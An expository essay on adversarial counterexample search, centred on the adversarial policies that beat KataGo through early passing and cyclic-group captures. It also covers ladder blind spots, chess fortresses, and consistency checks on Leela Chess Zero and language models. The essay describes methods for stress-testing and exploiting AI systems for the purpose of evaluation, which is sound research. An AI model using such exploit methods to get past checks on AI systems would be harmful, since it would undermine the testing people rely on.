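# Adversarial counterexample search as a test for missing general concepts in strong AI models

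## Why near-perfect scores can hide a missing concept

Counterexample search tests a computer model by looking for legal inputs on which it fails, instead of sampling typical inputs and counting successes. A counterexample is a legal input that the model gets wrong but would get right if it had the competence people claim for it. Researchers have run such searches on programs that play board games, neural networks trained to do arithmetic, and language models that solve reasoning problems.

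The strongest example comes from the board game Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, an open-source program whose later versions play far above human level. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game two stones ahead and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Even with that lead, worth about 17 points by the estimate in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he lost the first game badly. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, which could not happen if playing strength were a single quantity.

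### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how often a model $f$ succeeds on inputs drawn from some usual distribution $D$, such as benchmark items or positions from ordinary games: $\Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) \text{ is right}]$. Worst-case performance is how the model does on the legal input, or against the legal opponent, that it handles worst. On a task with right and wrong answers, one wrong answer on any legal input is enough to make worst-case performance a failure.

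A model can score almost perfectly on a random test and still fail every input of a certain class. Suppose that the class makes up 1 in 100,000 test items, and that the model gets every item in it wrong and everything else right. Its expected score is 99.999%. A test of 10,000 random items will contain no member of the class about nine times in ten, in which case the model scores 100%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of drawing at least one member needs about 300,000 random items.

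Scattered mistakes make a missing concept harder to spot. If the model also errs on 1 in 1,000 ordinary items, a test of 100,000 items turns up roughly a hundred ordinary errors and one error from the class of inputs that requires the concept. The score doesn't distinguish that error from the others, even though the model would also fail on a thousand more inputs like it. The class may also be far more common in use than in the test, where it makes up 1 in 100,000 items, because an opponent who can steer the game towards it may do so in every game.

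### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals don't count) form a group, and an empty point next to any stone in the group is a liberty. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board, so even a group of forty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty left.

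An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. The opponent can play inside a one-point eye only if the move fills the group's last liberty and captures it, because otherwise the stone would have no liberties. A group with two separate eyes can never be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group alive if it can make two eyes or otherwise avoid capture permanently, and dead if nothing can save it, even while its stones are still on the board. When two opposing groups each lack two eyes and can survive only by capturing the other, they are in a capturing race. In simple races, players can tell who will win by counting liberties.

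The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position, and superko extends the ban to any move that would restore an earlier position of the whole board.

Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores the points it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a few extra points, the komi, for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs usually play under rules that score the board as it stands, so a player may have to actually capture dead stones to get credit for them.

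A cyclic group forms a closed loop around a large area, unlike most large groups, which have branches and loose ends. In the positions that matter here, which the project website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes, enemy stones sit inside the loop and also surround it from outside. The loop then has liberties on its inner and outer edges, and it is captured when the opponent has filled them all. Its size doesn't protect it. To survive, it needs two eyes, a link to a living group, or a capture that breaks the encirclement, and the player defending it has to notice in time that it has none of these.

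### General algorithms, heuristics and missing concepts

Two procedures for counting a group's liberties in Go can agree on almost every position even though only one of them is general. The general one starts at any stone in the group and marks it. It then marks every touching stone of the same colour, repeats this from each newly marked stone, and stops when there are no more to mark. Finally, it counts the empty points next to marked stones, each point once. This is a general algorithm because it gives the right answer for every input of the claimed kind, here a group of any shape.

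A procedure could instead pass running totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties beside it to the total it receives from its neighbour. On a line of stones with two ends, the totals would be right or nearly right. On a ring, a total can travel all the way round and get added to itself, so the procedure overcounts the group's liberties. Patches could deal with common shapes one by one. The result would be a collection of heuristics, or partial rules, that are each right on some inputs and together cover almost all of the usual ones.

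The second procedure does not distinguish between stones it has counted and stones it hasn't. A missing concept, as the term is used here, is a distinction like this one, which would settle a whole class of cases but which the network does not compute or does not use. The definition includes "does not use" because a network might carry the information somewhere in its internal activity and still make its decision without it.

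The ring example is invented, and only experiments can show whether KataGo's network does anything similar. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe the failure in similar terms in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, writing that leading Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily. Other domains also have candidates for missing concepts, such as long chains of carries in addition.

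A high average score does not show whether a model uses a general algorithm or a good enough collection of heuristics, because the two give the same answers on nearly everything the test contains. Their answers differ on rare inputs, and counterexample search is any procedure, human or automatic, that deliberately looks for failures there.

The inputs to search depend on the model. For a Go program, they are the positions that legal play can reach. For a language model, they are sequences of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of words, word pieces, digits and symbols. Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers before computing anything else. The model then gives a probability to every possible next token. Because its input is discrete, the smallest possible change is to insert, delete or replace one token.

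### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In both programs, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ takes in a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives each move a probability, and the value $v$ estimates the outcome of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. People call these outputs the policy network and the value network, but they share most of their computation, so a shape that the shared part represents badly can mislead both.

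The program does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it walks down the tree by choosing at each step the move $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

the form given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found so far behind that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much to explore. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the result updates the averages along the path. Each such walk is one visit. After a fixed number of visits the program plays the move it has visited most, or draws one at random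 with the odds weighted by visits.

KataGo plays much better with more search visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that its strongest network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, ranked among the top 500 players in the world with 8 visits a move, and passed the best humans somewhere beyond 128. At 512 visits, they estimated that it was more than 600 Elo points above the top human. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. These figures assume that strength is transitive, so that a player who beats strong players also beats weak ones.

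Search still depends on the network's policy and value estimates, so errors in either can mislead it. If every move looked equally good, the rule above would spread visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities, and a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would not be tried until about the 10,000th visit. Averaging many value estimates cancels out errors that vary from position to position, but an error that the network repeats wherever a certain shape appears will remain, at least until the search runs deep enough to reach the capture itself.

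### What self-play promises

The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. Both sides choose moves by search, the rules decide the result $z$, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the value towards the game's actual result. The second pulls the policy towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the distribution over moves produced by the search, and the last discourages large parameters (this $c$ is not the constant in the search rule). The improved network then plays the next batch of games. AlphaZero began with random parameters and added noise to the policy during these games so that it would sometimes try unusual moves.

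People had good reason to expect self-play training to remove weaknesses. A network that mistakes a doomed group for a safe one should lose games because of it, and each loss corrects its value estimate. Wu gave KataGo an extra training target that speeds up this kind of correction. The network must predict who will own each point of the board at the end as well as who will win, so a lost group shows up directly as stones it wrongly marked as safe. Self-play also supplies an opponent that improves along with the learner, and any exploit that is easy to find ought to turn up in millions of games. Go seemed the most favourable setting for this approach because it is adversarial, so good results against strong opponents should be some evidence about worst-case performance as well.

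A theorem about fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play dating from 1951, supports this hope. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The exploitability of a fixed strategy $\sigma$ is $\max_\tau u(\tau,\sigma) - v^*$, the most any opponent strategy $\tau$ can get against $\sigma$ minus what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

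Real training meets almost none of the conditions. It takes small steps towards a better reply and never computes the best one, which is infeasible in a game with around $10^{172}$ possible positions. AlphaZero also trained against its latest version, not an average over its past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that only answers its current self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so every new version beats the last without any overall progress. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that training against the current version can overfit, and recommends keeping past versions as opponents. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, did require each new network to win 55% of its games against the best one so far before replacing it, but this tested only average-case performance against a single opponent.

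In self-play, both players make the same errors of judgment. If the network rates every ring of stones as safe, the side that could capture one doesn't spend moves trying, the ring survives, and the result of the game reinforces the error. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely source of the cyclic weakness because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck with a way of judging groups that works except on loops. The rarity of these positions adds to the problem. KataGo's 2022 network had learned from about 57 million self-play games, and if a decisive cyclic group arose in 1 in 100,000 of them, that would be fewer than 600 games, many of which might reinforce the same error.

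Even an unexploitable player need not judge every legal position correctly. Being unexploitable only guarantees its results from the opening position, against any opponent. A player that always avoided large loops could be unexploitable and still misjudge any loop that someone set up on the board.

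## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as a failure

Counterexample search needs a claim that a single input can refute. "KataGo is superhuman" usually means that it beats the best humans in ordinary games, and one lost game doesn't refute that. What counts as a failure also depends on the claim. Suppose a Go program misjudges rings of stones but never lets one arise in its games. Whether this is a failure depends on what people claim about the program.

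### Making the claim refutable

To turn "the model can do X" into such a claim, a tester has to specify the legal inputs, the required output, the resources the model may use and the access the searcher has to it. Let $L$ be the set of legal inputs, let $R(x,y)$ mean that $y$ is an acceptable output for input $x$, and let $f_b$ be the model running with resources $b$. The claim is then

$$R(x, f_b(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in L,$$

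and any $x$ in $L$ that breaks it is a counterexample. If the model's output varies from run to run, the claim also needs a success rate, such as 99 right answers in 100 runs on every input, and the searcher has to run a suspicious input many times.

"The model can add" might become the claim that the model gives the exact sum of any two whole numbers of up to 20 digits, in one answer and without a calculator. A comparable claim for KataGo is that, in every position that can arise in its own games, KataGo with 4,096 visits a move never gives up a winning position through a mistake that an amateur would avoid.

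The phrase "in its own games" limits the claim to positions that KataGo's own play can reach. Wang and colleagues discuss an attack that falls outside this limit, in which Lan and colleagues added two moves to a position and got KataGo to play badly with fewer than 50 visits. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and the move history in these inputs implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. The attack therefore counts against a claim about every legal position, but not against this narrower one. Wang and colleagues let their adversary only place stones or pass, as an ordinary player can.

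Searchers can have one of three levels of access. With white-box access, they can read the network's weights and calculate how small changes would affect its output. With gray-box access, which Wang and colleagues assumed, they can run the network on any input and read its move probabilities and value estimates, but not see the weights. With black-box access, they see only the model's final answers or moves. Wang and colleagues also kept the network under attack fixed, so it could not learn from its losses, as is usual for a program that people download and run.

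Access to a model's internals can make counterexamples easier to find, but it doesn't change which inputs count as counterexamples. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a model that predicts from the facts of a case whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the predicted probability was already close to 50%. They then used the model's attention weights to pick the fact it relied on most. Rewording that fact flipped half of its predictions of "no violation".

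### Oracles and their weak points

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is wrong. For addition, the oracle can be a short program that computes the right answer. It can still make mistakes in edge cases, for instance if it misreads the format of a correct answer or follows a different convention from the question.

A solver can search for a solution to a logic puzzle or check a proposed one. It may run out of time, it works only on the formal version of the puzzle someone wrote, and it has to detect when a puzzle has no solution.

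Chess engines can stand in for solvers, but they only estimate the value of most positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) marks a move as right if it matches the single best move according to Stockfish, a leading engine. The reliability of such a reference depends on how deeply the engine searches. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish at a depth of 12 half-moves to grade language models on positions with only one legal move. When they searched to depth 18, they found that 224 of the 2,179 graded answers were for positions with a forced mate that the depth-12 search had missed.

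The rules of a game determine who won, so nobody has to judge the moves. But the result doesn't show which of 250 moves lost the game, and it depends on the scoring rules. To find the mistakes, a Go expert on Wang's team went through lost games and marked the last point at which KataGo could still have won. This is slow (one of the analyses covered ten positions), and the expert had to choose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. Human judgment is also questionable when the program usually plays better than the judge, unless the human can demonstrate the error, for example by capturing the stones.

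### Consistency rules for when nobody knows the answer

Sometimes a tester can show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues write such a rule as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots),$$

where $P$ is a relation between inputs that guarantees the relation $Q$ between their true answers. If $P$ holds and the model's answers break $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which. Proving that a model always obeys such a rule is usually hard, but one violation is enough to refute it.

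They applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that rates positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program is superhuman at the setting they used, which searches 400 positions per evaluation.

- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and no castling rights.
- Swapping the two sides' positions should not change the rating for the player to move.
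- If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- The rating should hardly change after the move that Leela itself recommends.

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
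| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The claim should include a tolerance, because a gap of 0.05 may be only noise in the estimate, while a gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Rotating or reflecting the board produced gaps that large in about 180 positions. Some inconsistencies also affect play. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed mate, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move was played.

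Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish also failed all four checks. But Hu and colleagues cite later work by Martin and colleagues, who found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper, and who report that every position has a depth beyond which the differences disappear. At least some of these failures therefore seem to result from limited search, which makes them weak evidence of a missing concept.

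Passing a consistency check is even weaker evidence, because a model can be consistently wrong. A Go program that rates every ring of stones as safe will give the same wrong answer when the board is rotated. KataGo averages its move probabilities over rotated and reflected copies of the current position, so a rotation check would probably reveal little about KataGo.

Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on language models. When they asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Prompting it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but the share of cases where it gave very different answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another. Rewording a question is also a less reliable oracle than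 rotating a board, because it can subtly change the meaning. A follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measures an inconsistency by how much a trader could profit from betting against the model's forecasts.

### Rotated chess positions and language models

Hu and colleagues used board symmetries to test six language models from late 2025, five of which answered without step-by-step reasoning. They rotated 500 pawnless chess positions by 180 degrees and asked the models to evaluate both versions of each. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations differed by no more than the value of three pawns, which is roughly that of a knight or bishop. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. DeepSeek Chat was consistent on only 1.6%, although it reached 76% in a separate test with boards reflected left to right.

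Most of the refusals came from misreading the board. The models declined to evaluate a rotated position 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the same positions before rotation. In 818 of those refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. The models received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and rotation puts the pieces in an unusual order. The results refute the claim that these models evaluate any legal position consistently, but they are weaker evidence about the models' chess judgment. The test set also included 223 flawed pairs in which the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were equivalent only according to Stockfish's estimate.

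The study also shows why testers should decide in advance how to count refusals and unfinished answers. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average gap on rotated pairs, but the averages left out refusals and claims of forced mate. They covered 366 of the 500 pairs for GPT-5.1 and only 32 for DeepSeek Chat. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned nothing in 144 calls because it reached the 8,000-token limit. Those calls are failures if the claim includes that limit, but they don't show what the model would have answered with a higher one.

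### Telling a special weakness from ordinary imperfection

Every practical Go program has weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach. Someone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, but this would show only that a stronger player exists. Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. A generally stronger player would not lose to the baseline. They also track how much computation the adversary uses, since an attack that took as much computation as training the victim would be less informative.

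The baseline player was one of the authors, a Go novice, who beat both of the adversaries they trained against KataGo. This third comparison put the adversaries at a slight disadvantage, because they chose their moves by predicting that the human would play like KataGo. The authors doubt that a better model of the human would have helped much. Non-transitivity shows that an adversary exploits a weakness particular to its victim, but it doesn't identify the weakness or show whether a missing concept causes it.

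Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness for Go. A program is *human robust* if nobody can get it to make a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. It has high *training-compute robustness* if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computation, and high *inference-compute robustness* if it can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching more during the game.

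The human standard comes closest to testing for a missing concept, because it excludes mistakes that are too deep for any human to see. But applying it requires a human judge and a decision about how skilled the imagined human is. The other two standards are easier to measure but have no natural threshold for failure. A successful adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better one may exist.

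### The pass-adversary

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues describe shows how much can depend on the wording of a claim. Trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner of the board, let KataGo surround most of the rest, and scattered weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead.

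The scoring rules explain the result. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the usual rules for computer Go, players score the points their stones occupy and any empty region that touches only their own colour. Suppose White surrounds an area of 31 points that contains one hopeless black stone. Human players would give White all 31 points. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, Black gets one point for the stone, and if the 30 empty points form one region, nobody scores them because that region touches both colours.

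In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, but it was one move from losing by about 86. Even a simple program that played random moves near the edge of the board could trigger the error, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search.

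Many Go players objected that KataGo had made no mistake. Critics in the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* pointed out that KataGo would win these games under the rules humans use. One commenter praised it for playing the way its human users want. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, argued in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 that the attack targeted the documentation and interpretation of the rules more than the model.

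Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and the team had turned off the options that make it pass early to suit human opponents. The training rules do remove some dead stones automatically, but only from territory whose surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed for the rest of the game, and KataGo's areas did not meet that condition. Adam Gleave, a co-author, explained this in the Reddit thread and said that the team had not changed KataGo's scoring. Pelrine then accepted that the attack did more than exploit the rules, and later became a co-author.

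The critics' better argument was about search. With a few visits, KataGo examines what happens if both players pass, finds that it would lose, and plays on. When the pass-adversary simulated KataGo's search, it won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had reported that its adversary won more than half its games against KataGo with "near-superhuman" search. KataGo's primary author objected in the Reddit thread that 64 visits might be near-superhuman in familiar positions, but not in positions so far from its training. Programs in serious matches use millions of visits per move.

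Each side was right about a different claim. The pass-adversary refutes the claim that KataGo's network, without search, can hold on to a won game under rules it trained on, but not the same claim about KataGo as people normally run it. It also doesn't clearly show a failure by the human-robust standard because, as Wang and colleagues concede, a human used to removing dead stones by agreement might pass too.

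The researchers patched KataGo and searched for counterexamples again. The patch stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside the territory it would keep even if it never played there again. The pass-adversary then lost every game, which confirmed that early passing had caused the earlier defeats. The patched program was only slightly weaker in normal play, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search.

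The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. A player with nothing else to do should therefore pass, but the patched program had to play. In one example, the original passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version could lose by 25.5. One new adversary learned to set up such positions. It beat the patched program but lost to the original, so its wins were evidence of a flaw only in the patch. Another run produced the cyclic attack, which also beats the original KataGo. It wins by capturing a large group, so the result no longer depends on how the rules treat dead stones.

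## Starting from weaknesses that human experts already know

The easiest way to find counterexamples is to ask people who have played against the program. Strong players collect its blunders, often for years. A searcher can look for a concept that the blunders have in common, build a set of positions that require it, and measure how often the program fails on them. The measurement matters because a list of memorable blunders doesn't show whether the program fails on all such positions or only a few.

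### Ladders

A ladder is often the first tactic that a Go beginner learns. It starts when a stone has one liberty left. The defender extends by adding a stone next to it, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, so the defender has to extend again, and the chain zigzags diagonally across the board. If the chain runs into the edge or the attacker's stones, the attacker captures all of it. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones, it usually escapes and leaves the attacker with a trail of weak stones.

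Neither side has a real choice during a ladder, so reading one out takes patience but little judgment. A ladder can last for dozens of moves, though, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide it. Many players skip the reading and use a shortcut, described in MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. They look along the six-point-wide diagonal strip that the ladder will follow and see whose stone is in the way. This settles most ladders, although several stones in the strip can make the result harder to judge.

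In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested whether a superhuman Go program, Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, learns to handle ladders. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, but its estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, and the team lists ladders among the weaknesses behind these drops. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server where this version had played, took the decisive position from each, and added rotations and reflections to make 800 positions. They then tested the final program's network at many points during its training, which covered about 20 million self-play games.

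The network's mistake rate on ladders never settled near zero. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, stayed fixed. The mistake rate rose after each cut in the learning rate, then fell again. Searching 6,400 positions a move instead of 1,600 generally reduced mistakes, but the program still made some late in training.

Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorised specific situations. They think its convolutional design, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, is poorly suited to ladders. The fluctuating mistake rate fits their explanation, since a network that had learned to trace a ladder's path would probably not keep getting worse at it. A more direct test would move one distant stone so that the ladder's outcome changes, and check whether the network's answer changes too. The explanation may also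 not apply to newer designs such as transformers, which KataGo's official releases have supported since July 2026, according to KataGo's training website (2026).

A short program can read out a ladder, so testers have a good oracle and developers have an easy fix. KataGo runs such a program and gives the results to its network as extra inputs. These inputs mark which stones the opponent could capture in a ladder, now and on each of the last two turns, and which moves would capture enemy stones in a ladder. Wang and colleagues consider the problem solved in KataGo. But because the network receives the answer, a good score on ladders no longer shows whether it could work out ladders itself.

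When Wu removed all of KataGo's Go-specific inputs, along with two minor adjustments to how it passes, the program needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. He removed them together, so the result doesn't show how much the ladder inputs contributed.

### Large groups, a difficult opening and mirrored moves

Go programs also sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is one move from capture. Wang and colleagues report that the known cases were slightly unusual positions, but that an intermediate human player would easily have judged them correctly. KataGo again addresses the problem by giving the network the answer, using inputs that mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties.

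This fix covers only the last stage of a capture. A large group with eight liberties may already be lost if the groups around it have ten. But the inputs described in Wu's paper don't distinguish eight liberties from eighty, so the network has to compute the difference itself. By the time the group is down to three liberties and the inputs mark it, it may be too late to save.

The Flying Dagger, an opening sequence associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, required a different kind of fix. Some of its variations are extremely complicated, and a player who misses certain unusual moves falls behind. No short program can supply the right move, so KataGo's developers changed the training games. According to KataGo's release notes, *Experimental Neural Nets*, between 5% and 10% of the data that shaped these games came from outside self-play. Some games started from these outside positions,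 and in others the developers made the search examine a surprising but possibly good move more thoroughly.

According to the notes, the new networks might still get the opening wrong and might be slightly weaker against earlier versions of KataGo, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely arise when the program plays itself.

In mirror Go, White answers each black move at the opposite point across the centre of the board. If the symmetry lasted to the end, White would win by the komi. Only the centre point has no opposite, so Black can break the symmetry by playing there. In 2019 games posted in Spight's thread *What about mirror go?*, players tried mirroring against Leela Zero and KataGo, and both programs eventually took the centre. Wang and colleagues say that mirroring wins occasionally but not reliably, because in a long game the program has many chances to happen to play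 a good move that breaks the symmetry.

KataGo nevertheless has special code for mirror Go. Its developer David Wu, who posts as lightvector, explained in *Mirror Go as white* that the code gently steers KataGo towards breaking the symmetry, and pushes harder in more difficult cases. The code is on by default when KataGo plays and off by default when KataGo analyses a position, because it distorts the reported winning chances. A tester who takes moves from analysis mode is therefore testing KataGo without this code.

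### Positions composed to be hard

Experts can also compose difficult positions. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black's stones stand in separate columns, and Black wins by joining them and capturing a large white group on the right. Black can join each neighbouring pair of columns in two places. If White plays in one, Black plays in the other, and if White plays elsewhere, Black joins any two columns. A human can follow this rule without reading ahead, yet KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, lost 40% of the time.

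KataGo could fail this often even if its network has the idea of answering one move with the other. Wang and colleagues suspect the difficulty comes from having to reply correctly every time over a long sequence. If the game took 20 such replies and KataGo got each one wrong 2.5% of the time, it would lose about 40% of its games. Measuring the error rate on single replies would help distinguish occasional lapses from a missing concept. The board is also quite unlike anything in a real game, so it tests only the broader claim about every legal position.

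Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyo-ron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is much harder for humans too. Many people consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves races between huge groups with no margin for error, and some early choices have effects 100 moves later. According to a blog post by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, earlier programs failed almost completely on it. The post lists large-scale fights and blind spots for unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs.

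In 2019, KataGo's developers trained it on this problem for a week, starting from their strongest network. About 70% of the self-play games began from positions in the problem, most of them taken from lines that humans or KataGo had explored, and the rest were ordinary games. Nobody gave KataGo the believed solution, but it rediscovered most of the surprising moves humans had found, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days.

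KataGo also suggested three new moves. In the best line known to humans, Black won by three points, but KataGo's moves turned this into a White win by one or two. Early human analysis supported the moves. Nobody has solved the problem, so the final result could not be checked against a known answer. KataGo still misjudged some lines or needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. The experiment showed that the program could learn this problem, but the post left open whether its trouble with large fights and unusual shapes had a more general remedy.

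### Fortresses in chess

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tried a similar remedy in chess and checked how far the learning carried over. Many of their positions were fortresses, in which one side is far behind in material but the other cannot break through, so the game is a draw. In a well-known example proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four white pawns. But the queen and rooks cannot move, and the bishops can reach only dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares.

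The team collected 53 blocked positions and variations on them, including a few that were not draws. A program judged a position correctly if its estimate after searching was within 0.25 of the true result, where a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. The table shows the percentage of positions that each program judged correctly.

| Program | Two minutes per position | Twenty minutes per position |
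|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |

AlphaZero's searches used 1 million and 100 million simulations, which the team treated as equivalent to the two time limits. The version that used 100 million had also trained for longer. Crystal is a variant of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses. That code gave it a clear lead over Stockfish 15 in the short test but almost none in the long one, so some of Stockfish 15's errors came from limited search. Even with 20 minutes, though, no program judged much more than half the positions correctly.

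The team then let AlphaZero start half of its self-play games from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions. Its score rose from 4% to 96%. (The 4% is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives 41% for what appears to be the same version and search budget.) To see whether AlphaZero had learned anything general, they trained it on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17. When they chose the 17 at random, so that the training set included variations of the same positions, AlphaZero got 15 right. It got only 2 right when the 17 were Penrose's original position and all its variations.

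One would expect this if AlphaZero had learned particular blocked structures without learning to check whether either side can make progress. But each test had only 17 positions, so the Penrose group may just have been harder than the others.

Small changes to a position show more directly what causes an engine's errors. In its notes on the positions, the team reports that a web version of Stockfish, not at full strength, correctly evaluated Penrose's position as a draw when Black had one bishop but got it wrong when Black had two. The second bishop is no more useful than the first because it is also confined to dark squares. Experts can also take such changes too far. One of the 53 positions gives White 19 pieces, which is impossible in legal chess because each side starts with 16 and never gains any, so an engine's failure on that position is not a counterexample to a claim about legal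 chess.

More recent evidence on engines and fortresses is mixed. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), neural networks have almost entirely removed players' doubts about how engines evaluate closed positions, though players' trust doesn't measure the engines' accuracy. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, using a transformer, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as decisively in its favor, and its evaluation stayed for more than 100 moves above a level that normally means a 99% chance of winning.

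The current version, Stockfish 18, has a rating of 3692, according to *PAWN* (2026), but that rating comes from ordinary games. Someone would have to run it on the same 53 positions, minus any illegal ones, to find out how well it judges fortresses.

### What experts knew about cyclic groups

Wu had seen Go programs misjudge cyclic groups years before anyone trained an opponent to exploit this weakness. In the forum post *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu (lightvector) recalled testing ELF and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and finding that both had great trouble with such groups. Go players already had a name for a related shape, the two-headed dragon, in which a loop can survive with eyes that would not normally save a group. Wu suspected that the networks were double-counting the loop's liberties.

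The expert knew the shape, had a plausible account of the missing concept, and had seen the failure in programs from different teams. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that an opponent could consistently exploit the failure. Wu noted that professional games contain too few natural examples to train on. His post says the new attack was the first time someone had automated a program to play for these positions. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until their adversary found it.

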